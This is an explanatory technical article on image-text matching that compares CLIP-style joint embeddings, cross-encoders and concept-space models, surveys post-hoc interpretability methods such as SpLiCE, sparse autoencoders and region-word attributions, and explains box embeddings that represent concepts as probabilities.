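# Matching images and sentences in a shared concept space: how it works, how readable it is, and what it costs in accuracy

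## Image-text matching, joint embeddings and concept spaces

Image-text matching is the task of deciding whether, or how well, a sentence describes an image. Image search uses it to find pictures that fit a phrase the user types. Most current systems turn the image and the sentence into two long lists of numbers and compare the lists. This works well, but no single number in either list stands for anything a person could name, so the score comes without an explanation. A smaller group of systems compares images and sentences using named concepts such as "red", "metal" or "dog", so that a person can check why a picture and a sentence matched.

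A picture of a small yellow rubber cylinder matches the sentence "There is a small, yellow, rubber cylinder" but not "There is a large, red, metal cube". *A Concept-Centric Approach to Multi-Modality Learning* (Geng and Tang, 2024) uses such a cylinder to illustrate a matching system built at Cornell University. The picture is typical of CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes of simple solids. CLEVR objects differ only in colour, shape, material and size, with 15 possible values in all, so each word describing one is plainly true or false. Ordinary photographs are harder, because a word like "busy" or "fluffy" can be more or less true.

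### Three ways to test a matcher

Researchers test matching in three forms, and a score in one form is a poor predictor of scores in the others. The simplest form is a yes/no decision on a single pair. Geng and Tang replaced the sentences of half their images with sentences drawn at random, so a program that guesses is right 50% of the time. The test's difficulty depends on the wrong sentences. If an image of a cylinder that isn't red comes with a sentence about a red cube, a program that registers only colour will still answer correctly. In their harder version, only some of the attributes change. For example, "There is a large, metal, red cube" becomes "There is a small, metal, red cube", so the program has to get the size right.

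In retrieval, the program ranks a whole collection. It should rank the picture of the cylinder first when given the sentence about it, and a correct sentence first when given the picture. The usual measure is R@1, the percentage of queries for which a correct item ranks first. The two standard tests, COCO and Flickr30k, use photographs with about five human-written captions each. *ELIP* (2025) gives their sizes as 5,000 images and 25,010 captions for COCO, and 1,000 images and 5,000 captions for Flickr30k. Random ranking would put the right COCO image first for one caption in 5,000, or 0.02%.

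A program can lose R@1 points on COCO for a good answer, because only an image's own five captions count as correct and, as *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) points out, many other captions also describe it. *Whispers from the Neighbors* also found that short captions make harder queries. The standard Flickr30k file lists each image's captions from longest to shortest, from 18.1 words on average down to 7.9, so testing with only the first caption of each image inflates the score.

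Zero-shot classification uses an image-text matcher as a classifier. The program puts each class name into a stock sentence such as "A photo of a cylinder", scores the picture against each sentence, and picks the class whose sentence scores highest. "Zero-shot" means the program has not been trained on labelled examples from the test's own dataset. The common benchmark is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

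### How a joint embedding scores a pair

The best-known matcher is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced at OpenAI. It is a dual encoder: one network turns the image into a vector, another turns the sentence into a vector of the same length, and the two inputs meet only when the program compares the vectors. The space that holds both kinds of vector is a joint embedding. Write f(x) for the image's vector and g(t) for the sentence's. The score is their cosine similarity:

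$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the product of their lengths, so only direction affects the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The picture of the cylinder should have a higher cosine with its own sentence than with the sentence about the cube.

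Training does this by contrasting true pairs with false ones. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and fed them to the networks in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of image and text, of which N are true and N² − N are false. At CLIP's batch size, over a billion are false. For each image, the program converts its cosines with all N texts into probabilities, and the loss is large when the true text gets a low probability. The program does the same for each text across all N images, then averages the two losses.

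The conversion into probabilities uses a scale factor, which training adjusts along with the networks. Suppose the cylinder has a cosine of 0.30 with its own sentence and 0.20 with the other. At CLIP's starting factor of about 14, this gap makes the true sentence about four times as probable as the false one. At a factor of 100, the maximum Radford and colleagues allowed in order to keep training stable, the same gap gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so small differences between cosines can carry a lot of information.

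The cosine is not a probability, and training does not fix its scale, because adding the same amount to every cosine in a batch would leave CLIP's loss unchanged. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.178, well above zero, across 22,200 mismatched pairs of construction-safety images and descriptions. Matched pairs averaged only about 0.24. The gap is narrow partly because all the images and texts concern the same subject. In COCO, true pairs average about 0.30, according to *Modest-Align* (2025). Choosing between the cylinder's two sentences only requires comparing their scores. Judging whether a single sentence matches an image requires a cut-off, and a cut-off that suits one collection may be wrong for another.

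Later dual encoders changed the training as well as the data. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe a family of models from Google DeepMind whose loss treats every image-text combination in the batch as a separate yes/no question. They added further training tasks, such as writing captions. The gains over CLIP are large:

| Model | COCO, text to image (R@1) | COCO, image to text (R@1) | ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy |
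|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 36.5 | 56.3 | 75.5 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 56.1 | 72.8 | 85.0 |

Scores are higher for image-to-text search partly because any of an image's five captions counts as a hit, whereas a caption has only one correct image. The table also helps in judging concept spaces, which papers often compare with CLIP. Matching that 2021 model is a lower bar than matching the best dual encoders since.

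### Reading the pair together

A cross-encoder takes the image and the sentence as one input and produces a match score directly. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that the advantage of this approach, for search in general, is that every piece of the query can interact with every piece of the candidate in every layer of the network. Negation and exact wording, which are often lost when an encoder compresses a text into one vector, are more likely to affect the score. In the cylinder's case, the word "rubber" can interact with the image patch that shows the object's surface.

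Cross-encoders are slower to search with than dual encoders. A dual encoder can process a million pictures in advance and store the vectors, as *MASCOT* (2026) notes, so a new query needs only one run of the text encoder and a nearest-neighbour search. A cross-encoder would have to run the whole network a million times for each query. Practical systems therefore tend to use both. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a pair of models from Alibaba in which the dual encoder fetches the 100 best candidates by cosine and the cross-encoder rescores them. The cross-encoder scores each candidate by the relative probability it assigns to "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the candidate fits the query.

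Rescoring does not always help. On a broad set of retrieval tasks, Li and colleagues report an average score of 73.4 for the smaller dual encoder alone, 75.2 after rescoring with a cross-encoder of the same size, and 79.2 with one four times as large. On the image tasks within that set, however, the same-size cross-encoder lowered the score slightly, from 74.8 to 74.0, and only the larger one raised it.

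The two designs can also be combined in one model. *Align before Fuse* (2021) describes ALBEF, which first trains separate image and text encoders as CLIP does, then passes their outputs to a third network that predicts whether the image and sentence match. ALBEF uses the cosine-style scores to pick difficult wrong pairs for training the third network. A sentence about a small yellow *metal* cylinder is a more useful counterexample than one about a red cube because it is harder to tell apart from the correct sentence.

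None of these designs produces much that a person can interpret. The larger dual encoder of Li and colleagues produces 4,096 coordinates for each input, and its training does not tie any of them to a property a person could name. A cross-encoder does not produce separate image and sentence vectors to compare.

### Two kinds of concept space

A concept space represents images and sentences using the same set of named concepts. Some systems represent each concept as a region. Geng and Tang use boxes with sides parallel to the axes of a 50-dimensional space, and the overlap between two boxes represents how much the concepts go together. One network maps each image to a box in this space, and another does the same for each sentence. The box for an image of a small yellow rubber cylinder should land where the boxes for "small", "yellow", "rubber" and "cylinder" overlap. The correct sentence's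 box should land in nearly the same place, and the match score measures how closely the two boxes coincide.

A person can read the relations between boxes, such as how much of the cylinder's box lies inside the box for "yellow", but the 50 axes have no names.

The other main form gives each concept its own coordinate. It developed from the concept bottleneck model, a kind of image classifier. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a first stage that estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as the probability that the image contains something red. A linear formula then turns those values into a label, such as "apple" or "pear". A user who disagrees with a value can overwrite it and see how the label changes.

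Such a classifier can only choose among labels fixed in advance. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed that limit by adding a concept layer on the text side, so that any sentence, like any image, gets a value for every concept. The cylinder's picture and its sentence should both have high values for "yellow" and low ones for "red". The program multiplies the two values for each concept and adds up the products. The resulting score is closely related to CLIP's cosine, but each term in the sum corresponds to a named concept.

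The vocabularies differ greatly in size. Shi and colleagues use a general list of 15,000 concepts to match arbitrary images and texts, while Geng and Tang test matching on sets of at most 130 concepts.

### What "inspectable" can mean

Both groups present their systems as more open to inspection than CLIP. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claim interpretability without defining it and that the word covers several distinct ideas. For matching in a concept space, three questions need separate answers:

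1. **The meaning question:** do the parts of the representation have meanings that a person can check?
2. **The arithmetic question:** can a person follow the calculation from those parts to the score?
3. **The encoder question:** can a person see how the network arrived at the parts?

The meaning question has a forerunner in Lipton's "decomposability", the property that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. The arithmetic question has one in Lipton's "simulatability", the property that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Researchers still use both terms, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning procedure, such as whether training provably reaches a unique solution, whereas the encoder question concerns what a trained network does with a particular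 picture.

Whether the numbers in an embedding have known meanings is a separate question from whether a person can follow the arithmetic done on them. CLIP's final step is only multiplication, addition and one division, so a person could repeat it with a calculator, but this would explain nothing because the input numbers have no known meaning. Naming the coordinates isn't enough to give them known meanings. A coordinate labelled "rubber" might in fact respond to any matt surface, and only testing can establish which. Even a simple formula can be hard to follow if it has too many terms. Lipton argued that even a linear model can be too large for a person to take in, and a sum over 15,000 concepts is an example unless only a few of them contribute.

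Concept-space systems address the meaning of the values and the arithmetic of the score, with varying success, but they still rely on ordinary neural networks to encode images and sentences. Geng and Tang compute their boxes with a Vision Transformer for images and BERT for sentences. Shi and colleagues keep CLIP's two encoders and train only the concept layers on top; they call the scoring "fully inspectable" only from the concept values onward. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) notes that concept bottleneck models in general also typically use a neural network to predict the concepts. If such a network gives the rubber cylinder a high value for "metal", a person can find the wrong value, work out how it affected the score and set it to zero. Tracing what in the picture produced that value is as hard as tracing anything inside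 CLIP.

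## What a joint-embedding score reveals, and what can be added afterwards

CLIP's score is the cosine between an image vector and a sentence vector. Once both vectors have length 1, the cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. Which terms contribute most to a match depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, and another choice gives different terms for the same score.

Rotating two vectors together leaves their cosine unchanged but can change how much each coordinate contributes to it. Suppose a picture has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and a sentence has (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the two coordinates seem to contribute equally. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, the picture's becomes about (−0.14, 0.99) and the sentence's about (0.14, 0.99). The score is still 0.96, but it now splits into about −0.02 + 0.98. The first coordinate, which supplied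 half the score before the rotation, now slightly lowers it.

The same thing happens in CLIP's hundreds of dimensions. For any rotation matrix R, the product of R with its transpose is the identity, so

$$(Rf)\cdot(Rg) = f^{\top}R^{\top}R\,g = f\cdot g$$

Applying the same rotation to every image and text vector therefore changes no score or ranking. CLIP's training loss also stays the same, because it depends on the vectors only through their cosines, so the loss favours no particular set of axes. A rotated copy of CLIP would return the same search results, but any coordinate-by-coordinate explanation of them would change.

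CLIP's coordinates are as mixed as we would expect from this argument. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a few coordinates accounted for most of the separation between image and text vectors. Deleting those coordinates made the model significantly worse at its tasks, so they must have carried other information too.

The argument rules out reading single coordinates, but directions can still be meaningful. Rotating all the vectors turns the one for the word "yellow" and the one for a yellow cylinder together, so the angle between them stays the same. Some of the methods below look for such directions.

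A cross-encoder's score is even harder to break down into parts, because without separate image and sentence vectors there is no such sum to start from. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) derive a way to break down a dual encoder's score. One step works only because neither encoder's output depends on the other's input.

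Researchers have developed several post-hoc explanation methods for dual encoders. These methods are separate from the trained model and explain its output without changing it. Three kinds are relevant here. The first expresses a vector in words, the second learns a set of features from the vectors, and the third traces the score back to parts of the image and the sentence.

### Rewriting a picture's vector in words

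Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced SpLiCE in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. The method describes a picture's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for a few words. The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400m, a large public collection of web images. Bhalla and colleagues removed near-duplicates, kept the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, and ran each through CLIP's text encoder.

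These word vectors don't fit pictures as they stand. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two separate cones of the joint embedding, so two unrelated captions tend to have a higher cosine with each other than a caption has with an image. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the picture's vector, subtracts the average word vector from each word's vector, and rescales the results to length 1. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

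$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1, \qquad w \ge 0$$

Here z is the picture's centred vector and the columns of C are the 15,000 centred word vectors. The first term measures how badly the weighted words reproduce the picture's vector. The second penalizes the total weight, with strength λ, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. In the main experiments, 5 to 20 words per picture had nonzero weights. Negative weights are excluded to keep the lists readable, since "minus tiger" doesn't mean anything. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed them, the reconstruction improved marginally, but the lists matched human captions less well.

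All this assumes that CLIP represents a combination of concepts by adding their vectors. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two pictures on one blank canvas and approximated the canvas's vector with a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. For ImageNet pictures, the best-fitting weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But the weighted sum had a cosine of only 0.76 with the canvas's vector, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Addition is a fair first approximation for pictures and a better one for text, where the cosine was 0.88.

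The rewritten vectors still classify well. With 20 to 35 words per picture, zero-shot accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, an object-recognition test, and from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a scene-recognition test. It fell further on VOC 2007, another object test, from 92% to 83%. On ImageNet, the vocabulary limited accuracy because a couple of common words can't describe a "red-breasted merganser". Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

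SpLiCE reproduces the vectors themselves much less faithfully. The cosine between a picture's original vector and its SpLiCE version was often no higher than Bhalla and colleagues got with a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. They believe the missing part is non-semantic "noise", such as lighting or camera position, which classification doesn't need. That is plausible, but in their own examples SpLiCE listed some properties of this kind, including "macro shot" for one picture and "blackandwhite bw" for another. The experiment also doesn't separate noise from content that a list of short phrases can't express, such as which of two objects is on the left.

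So SpLiCE explains only part of the picture's vector and none of the sentence's. A user could use the word list to break down a score by taking the dot product of the rewritten vector and a sentence's vector. Up to a scale factor, the result is the sentence's similarity to the average image plus one term for each word on the list. The term for "yellow" would be the weight of "yellow" in the picture times the cosine between "yellow" and "There is a small, yellow, rubber cylinder". But that cosine is itself an unexplained CLIP score. The part of the picture's vector not captured by the words also contributes to the original score, and the list doesn't show how much.

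Changing the weights does affect what is computed from the rewritten vector. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in pictures of celebrities. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses dropped from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender dropped only from 97% to 96%. This result applies to a system that uses SpLiCE's vectors in place of CLIP's, and doesn't establish that CLIP's own output depended on those words to the same degree.

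Mahajan and colleagues tested a close relative of SpLiCE under much easier conditions. They trained a small CLIP model on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness and a few other attributes, with 26 possible values in total. They then trained an encoder to express each image vector in terms of 26 fixed directions, which were the model's own text vectors for those values. The features they examined responded to the attributes they were named after and not to unrelated ones. Setting the three thickness features to zero reduced accuracy on thickness to near chance and left accuracy on the other attributes almost unchanged. Named directions can evidently work very well when the vocabulary covers everything that varies in the images. No such list exists for ordinary photographs, and for those Mahajan and colleagues learned the features in training instead of fixing their names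 in advance.

### Learning the features from the vectors

SpLiCE's dictionary is fixed in advance, whereas other methods learn theirs from data, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out. The usual tool for learning one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes in a CLIP vector, turns it into a much longer vector that is nearly all zeros, and tries to rebuild the original from that. In one common form, the autoencoder computes

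$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z$$

where x is the CLIP vector, TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction. Each column of the second matrix is a direction in CLIP's space, and each coordinate of z measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active. The features have no names at first. A researcher names one by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by finding the word whose CLIP vector lies closest to its direction.

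In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on image and caption vectors from COCO for four models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They gave each feature a modality score, the share of its average activity that comes from images rather than text. A feature equally active on both would score near 0.5. Most scored close to 0 or 1, and features that responded to only images or only text accounted for almost all the activity.

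A match is harder to explain when the same concept has separate features for images and text. Suppose one feature responds to yellow things in pictures and another to the word "yellow". The picture of the cylinder activates only the first, and its sentence activates only the second. Multiplying the two sparse vectors coordinate by coordinate therefore gives zero for both features, although both inputs contain yellow.

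Researchers have offered two explanations for the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many single-modality features whose directions barely distinguish images from text. They attribute the split to the step that keeps only the strongest features, because a feature with slightly higher values for one kind of input survives the cut for that kind and rarely for the other. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trace the problem to CLIP itself. For each of 65 kinds of object in COCO, they found the feature that best identified the object in images and the one that best identified it in captions. The two features' directions had an average cosine of only about 0.49, where a perfectly shared concept would give 1. The explanations could both be right, since a cut-off can make a difference in direction worse.

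If Lee and colleagues are right, forcing an image feature and a text feature to share one direction must cost something. The best single compromise lies halfway between the two, and it loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared strength of each, where ρ is the cosine between them. At a cosine of 0.5, that is a quarter. Their alternative is to train one autoencoder for images and another for text, then pair up the features that tend to be active together on matching images and captions. They compared the approaches on a small CLIP model, using the sparse vectors alone to match COCO images with captions:

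| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to text (R@1) | Text to image (R@1) | ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared, with a penalty for splitting | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Two autoencoders, features unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two autoencoders, features paired | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Pairing more than doubles the shared autoencoder's retrieval score without worsening reconstruction. Retrieval is still weak compared with the larger CLIP model in the previous section's table, which scores 56.3 and 36.5 with its ordinary vectors.

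*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) introduced the penalty in the second row. For each feature, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared activities in the image and in the matching caption. One feature active at strength 1 in both adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate features add 2, so sharing a feature keeps the penalty lower. Combined with a technique that randomly switches off the same features for both inputs, the penalty raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 30.3% to 37.3% in their own tests. The original CLIP vectors scored 68.6%. Kaushik and colleagues also proved that a fully split set of features can always be replaced by a better-aligned one, but the proof allows one extra direction for every image-caption pair, so it is weak evidence that a compact shared vocabulary exists.

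Splitting also makes the features' names less reliable. There is no good reason to expect an image-only feature to lie near the right word, so the nearest word can be badly wrong. Kaushik and colleagues took a classifier that detects blonde hair in photographs and looked up which named features contributed most to it. With a standard autoencoder, the list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With their own autoencoder, most of the names described blonde people.

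Rebuilding the CLIP vector from the features gives much better accuracy than comparing the features directly. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) report that rebuilt vectors lost only 1–2% of zero-shot accuracy in one test on images. But a program that matches with rebuilt vectors is again comparing coordinates without meanings. *Sparse CLIP* avoids the reconstruction step by making CLIP sparse during training.

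It is possible to express the score of a single pair through split features, at the price of many more terms. If an image activates features with strengths zᵢ and a sentence activates features with strengths uⱼ, the product of the two rebuilt vectors is, leaving aside any constant offsets,

$$\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y} = \sum_i\sum_j z_i\,u_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. With 32 active features on each side, as in Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, the sum has 1,024 terms. Papadimitriou and colleagues use the same ingredients for what they call a bridge score, which is high when an image feature and a text feature often occur together in matching pairs and also point in similar directions. It links an image feature for surfboards, for example, to a whole cluster of text features about surfing. But they average it over a dataset, so it describes how CLIP usually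 connects pictures and words and not why one picture matched one sentence.

A learned dictionary can be relied on only in part, because many of its features change when it is trained again. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 vectors from different random starting points. On a scale where 1 means identical, the features agreed at only 0.16 on average, but the 512 most active of the 4,096 features, which accounted for about 99% of all activity, agreed at 0.92. Common features such as "red" therefore look like real properties of the model, while rare ones such as "yaks" may not appear in the next run.

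The second is that a dictionary fits only the exact version of the model it was trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors that left 22% of their variance unexplained. They then fine-tuned CLIP on a classification task and applied the same autoencoder to the new vectors. Only 19% of the active features stayed the same, and the reconstruction was worse than predicting nothing.

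### Tracing a score to image regions and words

The third kind of explanation starts from the score and identifies which parts of the two inputs produced it. The simplest version is a saliency map, which gives each image region one number for its importance. This suits a classifier but not a matcher, because in matching, a region's importance depends on how it fits, or fails to fit, something in the sentence. A single number can't show which word was involved.

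Moeller and colleagues instead assign a number to every pair of an image region and a word (strictly, a token, which may be only part of a word). They start from two blank inputs, a black image and a string of padding tokens. If s(a, b) is the score of image a with sentence b, and a₀ and b₀ are the blanks, the quantity they split up is

$$s(a,b) - s(a_0,b) - s(a,b_0) + s(a_0,b_0)$$

This removes whatever the image or the sentence would score when paired with a blank. To divide up what is left, the method moves from each blank to the real input in 50 small steps and records how each encoder's output responds to each part of the input. Multiplying the two encoders' averaged responses gives one contribution for each region-word pair. The contributions add up to the quantity above, apart from a small numerical error.

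The contributions add up to the score only if the three terms with blanks are close to zero. Suppose the cylinder and its sentence score 0.30, the two single-blank scores are 0.05 and 0.04, and the blank pair scores 0.03. The contributions sum to 0.24, which leaves a fifth of the score unexplained. This assumption needs checking for each model, because CLIP's scores can be well above zero even for inputs that don't belong together, as the average of 0.178 for mismatched construction images showed.

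To check whether the pairs make sense, Moeller and colleagues took objects mentioned in COCO captions and tested whether the region with the largest contribution fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. It did in 79.0% of cases for OpenAI's CLIP, compared with 54.6% for the best rival method. For a CLIP model with the same design but different training data, the figure was 63.3%, rising to 83.2% after further training on COCO. The result therefore depends on the model as well as the method, and either could cause a miss.

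When a picture contained two different objects that the caption mentions, the contribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the contribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%. CLIP apparently often lowers the score for a mismatch instead of ignoring it. About half of the clear failures involved things that usually appear together, such as the contents of a bathroom or a baseball field.

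Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that region-word pairs are not enough, because two words can change each other's meaning, and so can two regions. Their method, FIxLIP, approximates the score as a constant plus a term for each region, each word and each pair, including pairs within the image and within the sentence. It hides random subsets of regions and words, records the model's score each time, and fits the terms to those scores by least squares.

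An image of 196 regions and a sentence of 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs among them, so the fit needs a great many scores. A dual encoder can produce these with little computation because it encodes the masked images and masked sentences separately, and the program then compares every image with every sentence. About 1,450 of each give 2.1 million scores. The full explanation still takes far longer than a saliency map, which needs about a second.

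Baniecki and colleagues tested the methods on composites of four pictures, paired with a text that named between one and four of the objects. They measured how much of each explanation linked words to the right objects, where random guessing would score 0.25. A leading saliency method fell from 0.68 with one named object to 0.28 with four. With two or more named objects, the pairwise methods stayed between 0.78 and 0.92, and Moeller and colleagues' method did best. That method was much worse at predicting how the matching score would change when parts of the inputs were removed, with a correlation of only about 0.5. FIxLIP predicted these changes better, partly because it fits its terms to scores of this kind.

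Of the three kinds of post-hoc explanation, only this one directly explains the score of a particular pair, and it can show when a pair scored well for a bad reason. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, a caption containing the word "doll" matched its picture well, but the strongest link ran from "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar".

FIxLIP doesn't model interactions beyond pairs, it becomes less accurate as the number of regions grows, and its masked images look unlike anything in CLIP's training data. Moeller and colleagues apply their method to a late layer of each encoder, where information from different regions and words has already mixed, and they warn that the results are not guaranteed to be faithful. Neither method produces concepts. For the picture of the cylinder, the words "yellow", "rubber" and "cylinder" should all link to the same few regions, so a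 user would learn that CLIP connected "rubber" with the object, but not whether it responded to the material, the matt shading or the shape.

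## Concepts as boxes and how they are learned

Geng and Tang first fix a list of concepts, then train a space in which each concept is a box, and finally train the networks that place images and sentences in that space. A box has a size and can overlap other boxes, which lets it represent a probability. Post-hoc methods instead search for concepts in a space that was trained without a concept list.

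### Volume as probability

A box covers a range of values along every axis of the space. Two vectors describe it: m holds the lower end of each range and M the upper end. If the whole space has volume 1, the volume of a concept's box is the probability that the concept applies to an object picked at random. In d dimensions,

$$P(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} (M_{y,i} - m_{y,i})$$

Where two boxes overlap, the shared region is also a box, and its volume is the probability that both concepts apply:

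$$P(A \cap B) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \max\big(0,\ \min(M_{A,i}, M_{B,i}) - \max(m_{A,i}, m_{B,i})\big)$$

Along each axis, the overlap runs from the higher of the two lower ends to the lower of the two upper ends. If the ranges don't meet on even one axis, the whole product is zero. Dividing by the volume of B gives the entailment probability, the share of B's box that lies inside A's:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}$$

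CLEVR has two materials and eight colours, so suppose a square of area 1 has material on its horizontal axis and colour on its vertical axis. "Rubber" takes up the left half. "Yellow" is a strip across the full width, one eighth of the height. They overlap in a sixteenth of the square, so P(rubber | yellow) is 1/2 and P(yellow | rubber) is 1/8. Cosine similarity would give the same value in both directions. A strip for "red" directly above the yellow one shares no area with it, so P(red | yellow) is 0.

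### Why boxes replaced cones

*Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced this way of storing probabilities. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a largest member below both and a smallest member above both. For two boxes, the first is their overlap and the second is the smallest box that encloses them.

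Earlier models used cones, regions that start at a point and extend to infinity along every axis. Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier gave cones finite volumes so that they could represent probabilities, but cones still can't represent negatively correlated concepts. Vilnis and colleagues show this by mapping each cone to a box whose upper end is fixed at 1 on every axis. If two such boxes start at u and v on some axis, their overlap there has length 1 − max(u, v). This is never less than (1 − u)(1 − v), the length that independent concepts would need. Multiplying the lengths over all axes shows that P(A and B) is at least P(A) × P(B), so learning that B holds can never make A less likely. For example, learning that something is a plant can't lower the probability that it is a dog.

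Letting both ends move removes the problem. In a small test with 19 concepts and two dimensions, a box model assigned "plant" a probability of 0.20, which rose to 0.78 given "cactus" and fell to 0.00 given "snake". On larger data, the gain over cones varied. Boxes reached 92.2% accuracy, against 91.6% for cones, at predicting whether one noun is a kind of another in the dictionary database WordNet. Both were also used to estimate entailment probabilities between phrases from Flickr captions. On phrases containing words absent from training, the correlation with the true values was 0.900 for boxes and 0.854 for cones.

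No single box can represent "not white", because the region outside the box for "white" is not itself a box. Vilnis and colleagues can still calculate the probability that something is an animal and not white by adding and subtracting volumes.

### Softening the edges

Hard-edged boxes are difficult to train. Training adjusts each number according to how a small change would affect the loss. If the boxes for "white" and "snow" start far apart, their overlap is zero and stays zero after any small move, so training gets no signal to bring them together. For disjoint boxes, Vilnis and colleagues used a substitute formula that shrinks the smallest box enclosing both and enlarges the two boxes until they meet.

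Li, Vilnis and colleagues, in *Smoothing the Geometry of Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, found this substitute fragile and blurred the edges of the boxes instead. Patel, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Joint Hierarchies with Box Embeddings*, give the resulting rule, which replaces max(0, x) in the overlap formula with the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_t(x) = t\,\log(1 + e^{x/t})$$

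The temperature t sets the amount of blur. For overlaps much longer than t, softplus is almost equal to x. For a gap, where x is negative, softplus is small but positive and grows as the gap closes, so training can pull the boxes together. If two ranges of length 1 have a gap of 1 between them, the share of one inside the other is 0 with hard edges, about 0.000005 with t = 0.1, and 0.24 with t = 1. Li, Vilnis and colleagues report the largest improvement on sparse data, where most boxes should barely overlap.

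Geng and Tang use this softened volume, in a form equivalent to t = 1. They divide each side's softened length by the softened length of the whole space on that axis, which keeps P(y) on a common scale. This divisor cancels in P(A | B).

Softening makes the space harder to read. As Patel and colleagues note, every box now "intersects" every other, so no entailment probability is ever exactly zero. Their WordNet model could also give a high score to "a dog is a domestic animal" without the box for "dog" lying completely inside the one for "domestic animal". A person checking such a space should therefore use the calculated probabilities rather than a drawing of the boxes.

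### Boxes against other geometries

Li, Vilnis and colleagues worked with words and captions. *FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) tested boxes on visual concepts. Its system learns a new concept, such as a species of bird, from one or a few pictures and from sentences relating the new concept to ones the system already has. It represents each concept as a box and each object in a picture as a tiny box, and predicts where the new concept's box should go.

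They built the same system with two other geometries. The "hyperplane" version computes the score between two concepts from the dot product of their vectors, and the "hypercone" version uses their cosine. They tested whether the learned concepts followed the bird taxonomy, for example whether "white-eyed vireo" entails "vireo". They measured this with AUC-ROC, the chance that a true entailment scores above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a second test, the system answered questions about pictures after seeing one example of each new concept and reading the related sentences.

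| Geometry | Entailment between bird concepts (AUC-ROC) | Questions about birds (accuracy, %) | Questions about GQA photographs (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.855 | 81.3 | 56.0 |
| Hyperplane (dot product) | 0.638 | 74.1 | 54.2 |
| Hypercone (cosine) | 0.585 | 68.4 | 54.6 |

Boxes did best with fewer numbers per concept, 200 against 512. The entailment comparison gives boxes an advantage, though, because dot products and cosines are the same in both directions and can't distinguish "a vireo is a bird" from "a bird is a vireo". Mei and colleagues also point out that neither geometry naturally provides a conditional probability.

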